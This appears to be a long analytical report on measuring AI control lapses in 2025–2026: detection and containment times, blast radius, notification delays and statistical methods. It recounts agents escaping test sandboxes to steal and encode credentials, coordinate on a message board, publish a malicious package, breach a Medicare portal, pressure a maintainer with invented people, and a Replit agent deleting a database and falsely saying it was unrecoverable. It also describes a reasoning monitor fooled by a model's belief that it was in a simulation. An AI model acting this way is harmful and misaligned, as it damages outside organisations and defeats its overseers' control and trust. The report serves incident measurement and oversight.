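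Hugging Face also confirmed that agents had gained write access to its software supply chain, the code and packages that it builds and publishes. Its published packages matched their expected fingerprints, so that part of the blast radius was zero. But many other organisations download software from the company, and an altered package could have spread the loss of control to their systems. The agents' goal was to find out how a test was scored, and altering packages would have done little to help, so that goal may explain the clean result as much as any defence does. Agents with the same access but a different goal might have altered the packages.

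On 19 July, agents set up public entry points in OpenAI's cloud environment that potentially exposed part of its internal test infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI reports no outsider using them. A graph of reachable systems that starts only at the agents' own position would miss this exposure, because it leaves out what outsiders could have reached.

### Cases that are hard to count

Some effects fall between reach and damage. In the attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents replaced a trusted software image (a packaged program that other machines download and run) with one they controlled. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run the new image. This should count as one item of data changed and no additional systems affected. The machines that would have run the image belong to the reachable scope until somebody removes it. If the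 server records every download, the lack of evidence is close to proof that no additional systems were affected; otherwise, that number should be recorded as "unknown".

The count of credentials should include those that agents took but never used, because somebody has to replace them. The systems those credentials open are reachable but not affected. Testing a credential counts as using it, because the agent logs in to an account without permission, even if it does nothing there. The count should therefore distinguish between credentials that agents only took, those they also tested, and those they used for something further. Public information about the 956 secrets at OpenAI establishes that they were read, but not whether any were tested or used.

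Even the count of stolen secrets can be badly wrong. The agents at Hugging Face had encoded much of what they copied, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. A company that stopped at the plain search would have published the lower count and left the other secrets in service. Counting replaced credentials can overstate the number stolen, since Hugging Face also replaced secrets as a precaution.

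An agent can breach its limits by reading public data. The first outside page that agents reached on 8 July was an open-source project's public bug tracker, which anyone may read, but OpenAI had not intended those agents to go online. The visit didn't affect the project, so it belongs under data read, marked as public, and the project stays off the list of outside organisations. The 14 login tokens of Hugging Face users were also in a public dataset. Finding them harmed nobody, but the lapse began to affect the account owners when an agent confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform.

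Whether a copied file can be deleted depends on where it went. Agents brought a private 731 MB file back into OpenAI's own environment, where OpenAI can delete it. They placed other material in public repositories, where anyone could copy it. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the security firm HiddenLayer describes how its automated monitoring catalogued 544 objects in two such repositories and retrieved 510 of them, including copied files with their contents largely intact. The uploads spanned about eight and a half hours. Others could have collected the files without disclosing it, and deleting the repositories now wouldn't remove any copies they made.

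### Growth from one worker to several clusters

Blast radius is a total taken at the end of a lapse, so it doesn't show how quickly the damage grew. OpenAI reports that agents went from running commands on a single worker to high-level access across several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. Its event table and noze's summary give some of the steps. Times in this table are measured from the first command on a worker, at 16:07 UTC on 11 July.

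| Time since the first command | What the agents had gained |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commands on one worker |
| 1 h 51 min | Commands on several workers; cloud credentials |
| 3 h 46 min | Full control of a machine |
| 6 h 36 min | Administrator access beyond a single machine |
| Under 13 h | High-level access across several clusters |
| 32 h 43 min | Private source code copied out |

The growth was uneven. A single stolen credential, which had far more authority than anyone had intended, accounted for the jump at 6 h 36 min. Stopping the agents an hour before the jump would have prevented much more than stopping them an hour after.

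Hugging Face probably recognised the intrusion sometime on 13 July. By then, every event in the table had happened except perhaps the last. A response within four hours of the first command would have come after the agents took control of some workers and a machine, but it would have kept them out of the other clusters and away from most of the source code.

### Stopping at the end of 10 July

An earlier stop would have prevented all of this. noze gives daily totals for the actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, both on the agents' outside base and on Hugging Face's own systems. They add up to 17,613, which matches the total in Hugging Face's replay. The last column gives the average time per action, calculated by dividing the part of each day inside the company's window by the number of actions.

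| Day | Actions | Share of total | Average gap between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 21% | 21 seconds |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | 22 seconds |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | 1,130 | 6% | 45 seconds |

If OpenAI had stopped the agents at midnight at the end of 10 July, 12,699 of these actions, or 72 per cent, would not have happened. The agents would also not have accessed Hugging Face's production systems, because the first disclosure of internal data came at 04:38 on 11 July. The blast radius would not have included the 41 workers, the four repositories or the five datasets.

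The stop would have come too late for two of the three outside organisations. Agents had taken over the Modal customer's application and begun using the Organization 1 account on 9 July. They already held the 14 login tokens, which somebody would still have had to revoke. OpenAI would also have had to prevent new runs as well as stop the existing ones, because any new agent could have picked up the tokens from the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July.

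Even with better monitoring, OpenAI might not have been able to meet that deadline. A page at 04:38 on 10 July, the latest time consistent with OpenAI's claim for its new monitor, would have left about 19 hours until midnight. The actual network cut-off came between 12 and 36 hours after the alert.

The best day to stop the attack was 10 July, which was also the quietest full day. noze describes the activity that day as low-volume reconnaissance. An alarm triggered by the volume of activity would have been least likely to go off then, and agents were already inside by the time the volume rose.

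### Hours or actions

By the end of 10 July, 42 per cent of Hugging Face's window had passed, but only 28 per cent of the actions had taken place. A 30-minute delay in responding would have allowed about 24 actions on 10 July and about 160, almost seven times as many, on 11 July, so a response target set in minutes allows very different amounts of activity.

Counting actions corrects for this. It also makes it easier to compare a lapse by one slow agent with a lapse by hundreds working in parallel, or to compare lapses when faster computers let the same model do more in an hour. Periods when the agents are switched off add nothing to the count, which removes the distortion in time to relapse after OpenAI's repair of 6 July. Exposure in actions is the number of actions agents take between onset and containment. A team can estimate it in advance by multiplying the expected response time by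 the agents' usual rate of action.

An action is harder to define than an hour, though. Hugging Face grouped the 17,613 actions it counted into about 6,280 clusters of related steps, so counting clusters would cut the total by almost two thirds. One action can also start a script that runs for hours. The total also depends on which logs survive. Hugging Face's figure averages about 25 actions for each of the 700 attacking agents, which is very few for agents that worked for hours or days. It presumably omits most of what they did inside OpenAI's sandboxes, since the agents on the message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly the same period.

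Actions differ in importance. The theft of one powerful credential mattered more than thousands of failed attempts, and an agent that uses one long command is no safer than one that does the same work with ten short ones. Responders also work in hours, however fast the agents act. A log should therefore record both elapsed time and the number of actions, and define what counts as one action, such as each command or network request.

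## Other incidents of 2025 and 2026 measured the same way

The public record of the July attack is unusually detailed. For most other lapses, the companies have given only a day or a month, so the intervals can be measured only in days or weeks, and some can't be worked out at all. *Notification delay*, the time from recognition until the responsible organisation tells those affected, matters more here than it did in July. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion when OpenAI worked out whose agents were responsible, but several of the victims below noticed nothing until someone wrote to them.

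### Four developers and one test partner

Irregular, a security company, tests how well AI models can hack. In its exercises, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The exercises were meant to run without internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real companies.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three lapses among 141,006 runs:

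- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, because the fictional target had the same name.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access, but they did not prohibit going online or limit where to search, so going online was arguably not a breach in itself. Entering a real company's systems was a breach because Anthropic had no right to permit it, just as OpenAI had no right to permit the use of a stranger's login token in May. The onset is therefore the first unauthorised entry. Anthropic says only that the earliest cases occurred in April, so the longest detection time was between 85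 and 114 days.

Nobody at Anthropic ended these lapses. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even the longest would fill less than 2 per cent of an 85-day detection time. When a developer finds a lapse by reading old logs, the agent has long since finished. Unlike in July, detection time then measures how long the victims go without knowing that they should replace their stolen credentials. Stopping the tests on 23 July prevented new lapses but couldn't contain the old ones. At the end of July, Anthropic was still working on repairs with two of the victims and trying to reach the third.

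PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. The log should record the removal as an outside signal and leave it out of Anthropic's own signal delay, because a removal from a public library gave Anthropic no particular reason to check its own tests. Hugging Face's post in July, by contrast, described an attack by AI agents. Under the definition used here, the removal could still count as a first signal, which would make the signal delay about an hour and the recognition delay weeks or longer.

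The reported blast radius grew between the two accounts. In July, Anthropic described the most serious effect as access to credentials and to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In September it added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletion should be recorded separately from the access because the company may not be able to reverse it. Anthropic's count of three victim organisations may also be too low. Of the 15 systems that ran the package, it describes the owner of only one, a security company whose malware scanner installed it. The owners of the other systems were affected too, even if the model did nothing further there.

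Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after finding the lapses. It reached two of them, and neither had detected anything.

OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July and published it on 4 August. It reports that its model, too, mistook a real website for a fictional target of the same name, then found credentials for the site and used them. The affected parties had been notified by the time OpenAI published. OpenAI gives no date for the run, so the detection time can't be calculated.

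In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. The incident became public on 18 September, when Google confirmed a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Gemini guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed login details in the other two. Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. If that was when Google found out, detection took between about seven and thirteen weeks. If Google had seen the activity earlier, detection was faster and the gap between detection and public disclosure was longer.

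The blast radius looks small because Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the three systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Google made sure the companies knew, but she doesn't say when. Google also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

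Google says Gemini stopped by itself each time, so its safety checks had worked and Google didn't need to make an announcement. But stopping after getting in only limits the damage, because the guessed password keeps working until its owner changes it. Stopping once is also weak evidence that the model would stop again. Anthropic's research model stopped by itself too, but it continued the attack in most of the runs that Anthropic restarted from earlier points in the same record. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

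Anthropic has also changed its mind about the cause of its three cases, which is relevant to Google's argument that the behaviour wasn't misalignment. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that their conduct was reckless. A developer that judges a model's motive before deciding whether to disclose a lapse may have to reverse its decision weeks later. Developers can record the times and counts straight away because these don't depend on motive.

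Less is public about Meta's case than about the others. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. On 5 August, Meta confirmed a breach, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Huo called the statement very brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026). If Irregular told Meta in late July, when it told the others, Meta had known for one or two weeks before confirming the breach. Irregular said in a statement quoted in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During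 Security Tests* that investigators had contacted the affected organisations, but again gave no date.

These four cases are linked, so they are not separate tests of how quickly developers notice a lapse. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and the other developers at about the same time. The order of events suggests that Anthropic's findings led Irregular to check its other customers' tests, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, all these lapses were detected in the same week because of OpenAI's disclosure, and a later disclosure would have made every detection time longer.

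The victims can't simply be added up either. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real one, as do press accounts of Google's case. Irregular may have reused the same exercise, so models from different developers could have attacked the same company.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic's fourth case is older than the other three and took longer to find. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that it dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had left out a set of records that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, which is investigating the cases independently, so detection took between six and eight months.

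The agent broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and couldn't. Most discussions of containment are about agents that carry on when people want them to stop, but this agent had no way to stop. Giving every agent a way to end its own run would be an easy precaution, though it helps only when the agent uses it.

*Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a short notice by the security firm OffSeq, summarises SecurityWeek's article and lists the effects as stolen credentials, administrator access, changed settings and personal information read. That would be a considerable blast radius for one run, but the list is second-hand. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the case was no more severe than the other three.

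Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases is a useful but weak check, because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The result also does not rule out milder cases.

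Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the first three cases. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A separate set, which reads models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI case because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. OpenAI is relying on this method too. It would easily have flagged the July agents, whose reasoning was explicit, but it can fail when a model wrongly concludes that its victims aren't real.

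### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's own, larger search of old records covers tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search involves around 50 petabytes of data and some 7,000 processors, and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents by early October.

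One of them was Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. In June, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics, so the limit here is published data. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. The lapse began with the failed attempt under the attempt rule, and when the model got into the portal under the success rule.

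The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on e-mails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November.

| Date and time (AEST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI e-mails a public address for security tip-offs |
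| 11 September, 14:12 | Services Australia's security team finds the e-mail |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness |
| 15 September, 18:00 | Services Australia takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

Many reports date the break-in to 18 June, which is also correct, since it was still the 18th in San Francisco. But the time difference affects the best-known figure for the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from first access to the e-mail, which matches an American date for the start and an Australian date for the end. The elapsed time was just under 83 days. An extra day hardly matters over such a long period, but the same mistake would make a measurement in hours badly wrong.

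Detection took at most 55 days, and the notification delay was at least 28 days. Services Australia took another 5 days and 15 hours to shut down the portal, partly because nobody read the e-mail for more than a day. The agent's run had presumably ended in June, but the route it had used stayed open. If the portal's shutdown counts as containment, exposure time was about 88.5 days. It may have been longer if the agent had obtained credentials that worked elsewhere.

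It was unclear for some time whether the model had obtained any credentials. On 10 September, OpenAI said in an e-mail that it had no evidence the model had accessed any. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this and described the incident as low impact. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its account of the incident, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the material the model had retrieved. OpenAI still found no access to individual patients' records.

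Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. That was reasonable, since a vague warning can cause needless alarm and give an agency little to act on, but after four weeks or more OpenAI's notice was still inaccurate. Anthropic notified its victims after three days. Its early account was also incomplete, but two of the victims could start repairs almost at once. Kwon now thinks it is better to inform people with partial information. A partial notice should list each type of effect as confirmed, ruled out or still unknown, because readers may take "no evidence" to mean "ruled out".

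Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's e-mail. The agent had been blocked repeatedly before it got in, so the victim's systems may well have recorded something, but no alert led anyone to investigate.

OpenAI's review identified activity at other Australian government sites. IT-Online lists three besides the portal, and Information Age gives a total of at least five. At one health agency, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. At a Victorian state agency, they used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether outsiders were meant to have that access. A count of affected sites would not show how these two incidents differ in seriousness from the Medicare case.

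### Lapses found by outsiders and users

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents also wrote to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that agents made roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

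The press and the researchers made this lapse public, but they may not have been the first to find it. Fortune (2026) cites Reuters' reporting that unnamed OpenAI employees had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying the allegation about executives. It said in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had regarded the episode as similar to misalignment it had already described, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. If the employees' account is right, recognition came well before September. Treating the publication date as the recognition date would then make detection look slower than it was and hide the notification delay.

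All these cases arose in training or testing. The best-known lapse at a deployer is the July 2025 database deletion that Stix and colleagues cite. The agent belonged to Replit, which builds its coding product on other companies' models. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to change nothing, and he noticed the loss himself. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but a rollback restored it.

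Containment time hardly applies to a lapse like this, because the deletion was over before anyone could intervene to limit the blast radius. Denying the agent write access to the live database would have prevented the loss. Recovery time is the useful figure, and the agent's false statement can only have lengthened it. Public accounts generally give the dates of these events but not the times, so this case remains poorly measured. The UK AI Security Institute has better timings for the lapse it contained on 28 July, and it was arguably a deployer because it was running other companies' models.

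### The cases side by side

The first row repeats the second OpenAI episode for comparison. Dates are in 2026 unless marked.

| Case | Onset | First signal | Recognition | Containment | Notification of those affected | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July (monitoring alert), or by 17 July | 20 July for the attack on Hugging Face; 19 July for the agents' activity inside OpenAI | 20 to 29 July, by action | 20 July; Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | At least three outside organisations |
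| Anthropic, first three cases | April for the earliest | None known at Anthropic | 24 July, log review | Runs ended; date of full containment not published | 27 July for two organisations | Three organisations; 15 systems ran the package; user data copied and records deleted |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | None known before the review | August, log review | Run ended | By September | At least one outside organisation; reportedly credentials, settings and personal information |
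| OpenAI, Irregular test | Not published | Not published | By 29 July, told by Irregular | Irregular paused the tests; date not published | By 4 August | One website and its data |
| Google | May | Not published | By late July, told by Irregular | Model stopped itself; later steps not published | Date not published | Three companies; reportedly no data retrieved |
| Meta | Not given in August | Not given in August | Probably late July, told by Irregular | Not given in August | Date not published | One company; internal systems reportedly changed |
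| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June | Not published | By 12 August, log review | 15 September, portal taken offline | Sent 10 September, read 11 September | Non-public files, credentials and statistics; no patient records |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Not published | Reportedly weeks before September | Not published | Under way in September | About 17,000 posts on one wiki |
| Replit | July 2025 | The user's own observation | July 2025, by the user | Deletion finished before anyone could act | The user found it himself | One production database, later restored |

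Outsiders can estimate detection time more often than any other interval, though only roughly. For the Medicare case, they can set an upper limit in days. For Anthropic's cases, the range is weeks or months wide because the company gives only the month of onset. The estimate for Google depends on an assumption about when the company learned of the incident. Outsiders have no data from which to calculate detection time for Meta, OpenAI's Irregular case or the wiki.

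Only the July attack is documented in enough detail to separate signal delay from recognition delay. In the cases found by log review, there may have been no signal before the review began, because a record isn't a signal until a person reads it or a monitor checks it. For these cases, all of the detection time counts as signal delay, and a recognition delay of a day or less reflects how quickly the reviewers understood what they found, not how well the organisation watches its agents.

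Containment time is the measure least often available. The July attack is the only case in which a developer clearly cut short a lapse in progress. In Anthropic's cases the runs ended, in Google's the model stopped, and at Replit the damage was already complete. The victim shut down the Medicare portal at least 33 days after OpenAI recognised the lapse, and could not have done so before OpenAI told it. When a lapse leaves a usable route or credential at a victim's site, notifying the victim is therefore part of containment, and any delay in doing so adds directly to exposure time.

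In the two cases where the victims hadn't noticed anything themselves and the dates allow a calculation, notification came three days after recognition at Anthropic and at least 28 days after recognition in the Medicare case. The dates in Anthropic's fourth case are too vague to show whether notification lagged. For Google and Meta, the public knows only when the companies confirmed the lapses to the press. Google did so at least seven weeks after Irregular's warning.

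Even when the dates are well documented, a notification delay depends on when measurement starts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in mid-October that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident that it has identified something. He did not commit to a deadline, and noted that some governments want a thorough analysis first while others want to hear at once. If measurement starts when the company is confident, it can investigate for a month and still report a delay of zero. Measurement should start when a reviewer first identifies a probable victim and stop when someone at the affected organisation has read the message. In the Medicare case, measuring until the message was read adds 35 and a half hours.

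## Averages, undetected lapses and what a good score can hide

Organisations have taken anywhere from minutes to months to detect the lapses described so far. An organisation that has had several lapses will probably want to report a single figure. The usual choice is the mean, which is a poor summary of times that vary this much.

### Mean and median

Suppose an organisation has had six control lapses. Staff recognised five of them after 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 9 hours and 11.5 days. The sixth began 90 days ago and nobody has noticed it yet.

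| | Five detected lapses | All six, counting the last as 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean detection time | 57.5 hours | about 17 days |
| Median detection time | 2 hours | 5.5 hours |

The mean detection time for the five lapses is 57.5 hours, even though staff caught four of them within 9 hours. The 11.5-day lapse accounts for 96 per cent of the total, and without it the mean would be just under 3 hours. Including the sixth lapse raises the mean to about 17 days, and the mean grows by 4 hours for every day that lapse stays undetected.

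One very long lapse barely changes the median, so the median describes an ordinary lapse better than the mean does. But it would still be 5.5 hours if the sixth lapse lasted five years, and the longest lapses may well do the most harm. An organisation with only six lapses can list all six times instead of choosing between the mean and the median.

### Unfinished and unknown lapses

Statisticians call the sixth detection time *censored* because they know only that it exceeds 90 days. Leaving the lapse out makes the organisation look faster than it is, and so does entering 90 days, since that is only a lower limit.

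A *survival curve* avoids both errors by estimating the share of lapses still undetected at each time after onset. We can see how it uses unfinished cases by adding a seventh lapse that began an hour ago and is also still undetected. Whenever staff detect a lapse, the calculation multiplies the running share by the fraction of the remaining lapses that stay undetected.

| Time since onset | Undetected just before | Undetected just after | Estimated share still undetected |
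|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 5 | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 3 | 71% × 3/4 = 54% |
| 9 hours | 3 | 2 | 54% × 2/3 = 36% |
| 11.5 days | 2 | 1 | 36% × 1/2 = 18% |

The seventh lapse counts in the first two rows because it was still undetected at both times. It is excluded after that because nobody knows yet whether staff will detect it within two hours. Ignoring it altogether would put the share undetected after 2 hours at 50 per cent, and assuming that nobody will ever detect it would give 57 per cent.

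This works only if the reason for the missing end date has nothing to do with how hard the lapse is to detect. The hour-old lapse meets that condition, since it lacks an end date only because it is recent. If a team gave up on the cases that looked hopeless and marked them as censored, the curve would make detection look faster than it is.

The example is also slightly unrealistic, because an organisation can't list a lapse that nobody has noticed. Containment times can be censored in the usual sense, since staff know about the lapse while they are trying to end it. An undetected lapse is missing from the record altogether, which statisticians call *truncation*.

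Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they measure delays during an outbreak. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* reports that researchers rarely handle censoring and truncation correctly, and that the resulting errors are large enough to affect later work. A growing outbreak adds a further bias, and a rising rate of lapses would do the same. Many lapses would then be recent, and the only recent ones on record would be those staff caught quickly, so the average detection time would look too short.

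Disease surveillance can partly correct for cases that haven't been reported yet. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay* describes how this is done for HIV. Statisticians use past cases to estimate how long reports take to arrive, work out what share of recent diagnoses should have been reported by now, and scale up the count. By the same method, if 60 per cent of lapses are normally detected within a month, and a company knows of six that began a month ago, there were probably about ten.

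The calculation requires an assumption about how detection delays change over time, usually that they stay the same. But AI developers have begun searching their old records, which changes the delays considerably. Some lapses may also never come to light, and nobody can work out how many from past delays.

### The dispute over mean time to recover

Reliability engineers have argued about averages for years, mostly about mean time to recover. The best-known criticism, Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* (site reliability engineering), came from Google in 2021. Davidovič used data from three companies to simulate the effect of a product that shortens every incident by 10 per cent. He compared the mean duration in random samples of incidents with and without the product.

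The product worked in every simulation, but the mean often didn't improve. *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024) quotes a passage reporting that the mean stayed the same or got worse in 38 per cent of the simulations for one company, 40 per cent for another and 20 per cent for the third. In those cases, a manager looking at the mean could have cancelled a working product.

Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, reports the same result from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of more than 10,000 public incident reports that she started. Only one company's simulated results came close to the true 10 per cent, and it had thousands of incidents. She points out that the only way to get more data for the average is to have more incidents. She also thinks the durations are unreliable, because somebody has to decide when an incident began and ended. The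 VOID's reports advise organisations to stop using mean time to recover.

Benninghoff agrees about the mean but would still measure durations. His later *Measuring Incident Duration* uses the *geometric mean*, which averages the logarithms of the durations and converts the result back into hours, so a single extreme case has much less influence. For the five detected lapses above, the geometric mean is about 3 hours 20 minutes. He simulated incidents with a median duration of 70 minutes and checked how often a statistical test would detect a real improvement.

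| Real reduction in duration | Incidents before and after, each | Simulations in which the test detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to confirm a 10 per cent improvement, but 80 such companies pooling their records could do it in one. Benninghoff therefore defends duration as a measure for comparing large groups of organisations.

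Control lapses are a harder case because the public record has usable detection times for only a handful. The invented times above also vary much more than Benninghoff's. If real detection times vary as much, the samples would need to be about five times larger, and confirming even a halving would take around 500 lapses before the change and 500 after.

Defenders of these figures see other uses for them. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses them to decide where to invest. Arnott, in *What are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, suggests sorting incidents by type first, for instance by whether customers or the company's own monitoring found them. A developer could likewise sort lapses by whether live monitoring, log review or outsiders found them. Unlike a 10 per cent improvement, the differences between these groups may be large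 enough to show up in a small sample.

### The hidden denominator

A company can measure detection time only for the lapses it detects. Suppose a company has ten lapses in a year, catches eight of them after an hour each, and misses two. Its mean detection time is 1 hour. It then searches its old records and finds the other two, which began 150 and 200 days earlier. The mean rises to 35 days, even though the company has become better at finding lapses and its live monitoring is as fast as before. A competitor with the same ten lapses that never searched its records would still report a mean of 1 hour.

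Something like this may have happened in ordinary computer security. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security company's 2025 investigations of break-ins, puts the median dwell time at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Yet the share of break-ins that victims detected internally also rose, from 43 to 52 per cent. Better internal detection could have uncovered older intrusions and so lengthened the median. But Mandiant also describes espionage groups and insiders working harder to stay hidden, which would lengthen it without any change in detection.

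Grouping lapses by when they began can reduce the distortion. The company above could report that, of the ten lapses that began that year, it detected eight within a day. It would have to update this figure if a later search found more lapses from that year, but an old lapse discovered this year would no longer count against this year's monitoring.

Counting lapses is no more reliable than timing them. Benninghoff simulated a large firm that had a data breach about once every three years and then cut its risk by a quarter. Compared with the five years before the change, the five years after had fewer breaches in 48 per cent of the simulations, the same number in 24 per cent and more in 29 per cent. The firm would need about 250 years of data on each side of the change to be reasonably sure of seeing a drop. A developer may report fewer lapses this year because it was lucky or because it did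 not look for them.

### Drills

An organisation can compensate for the lapses missing from its records by staging some itself. In a drill, someone outside the response team arranges a harmless breach of limits and records its start time to the minute. A scripted agent might open a decoy file it has no permission to read, or try a fake password planted for the purpose. If nobody has noticed after two weeks, the organiser ends the drill and records a detection time of more than 14 days. A survival curve can include this miss as a censored case, whereas a real lapse that nobody noticed would not be in the records at all.

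Drills also give a detection rate. If staff catch 16 of 20 planted lapses, the rate is 80 per cent. An organisation that had detected eight real lapses could then estimate that about ten had occurred. This assumes that real lapses are as easy to notice as planted ones. They are probably harder to notice, which would make ten too low.

A perfect score in drills does not show that a team will catch every lapse. A team that misses one lapse in ten on average still has a 12 per cent chance of catching all 20 lapses staged in a series of drills. More drills reduce that uncertainty, but staff who face constant drills may begin to treat real alerts as exercises.

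People can only plant lapses they have thought of, and it is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI would have planned a drill in which agents ran a message board on a package server. A scripted agent also doesn't change its behaviour when somebody starts investigating. A real model could, but it might recognise the exercise and behave differently, and the organiser would be relying on it to stay within the drill. Drills are also a poor test of containment, because the organiser knows exactly what the agent touched. The slow steps in July were finding stolen credentials and tracing affected systems, and a drill with one decoy file requires neither.

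### 122 test runs in Britain

Calculating the rate of lapses per run requires a record of the runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the necessary counts for the lapse it contained on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had set seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated computer networks to compare the networks. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused.

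AISI reports ten runs across the two models involved. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine must have been Claude Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The overall rate of 8 per cent doesn't describe any of the models well. The 44 clean runs don't rule out misbehaviour by the other five models, because each had only about nine runs on average. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about one chance in 13 of getting through nine without incident.

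Runs are a better basis for a rate than actions, because one agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. The runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

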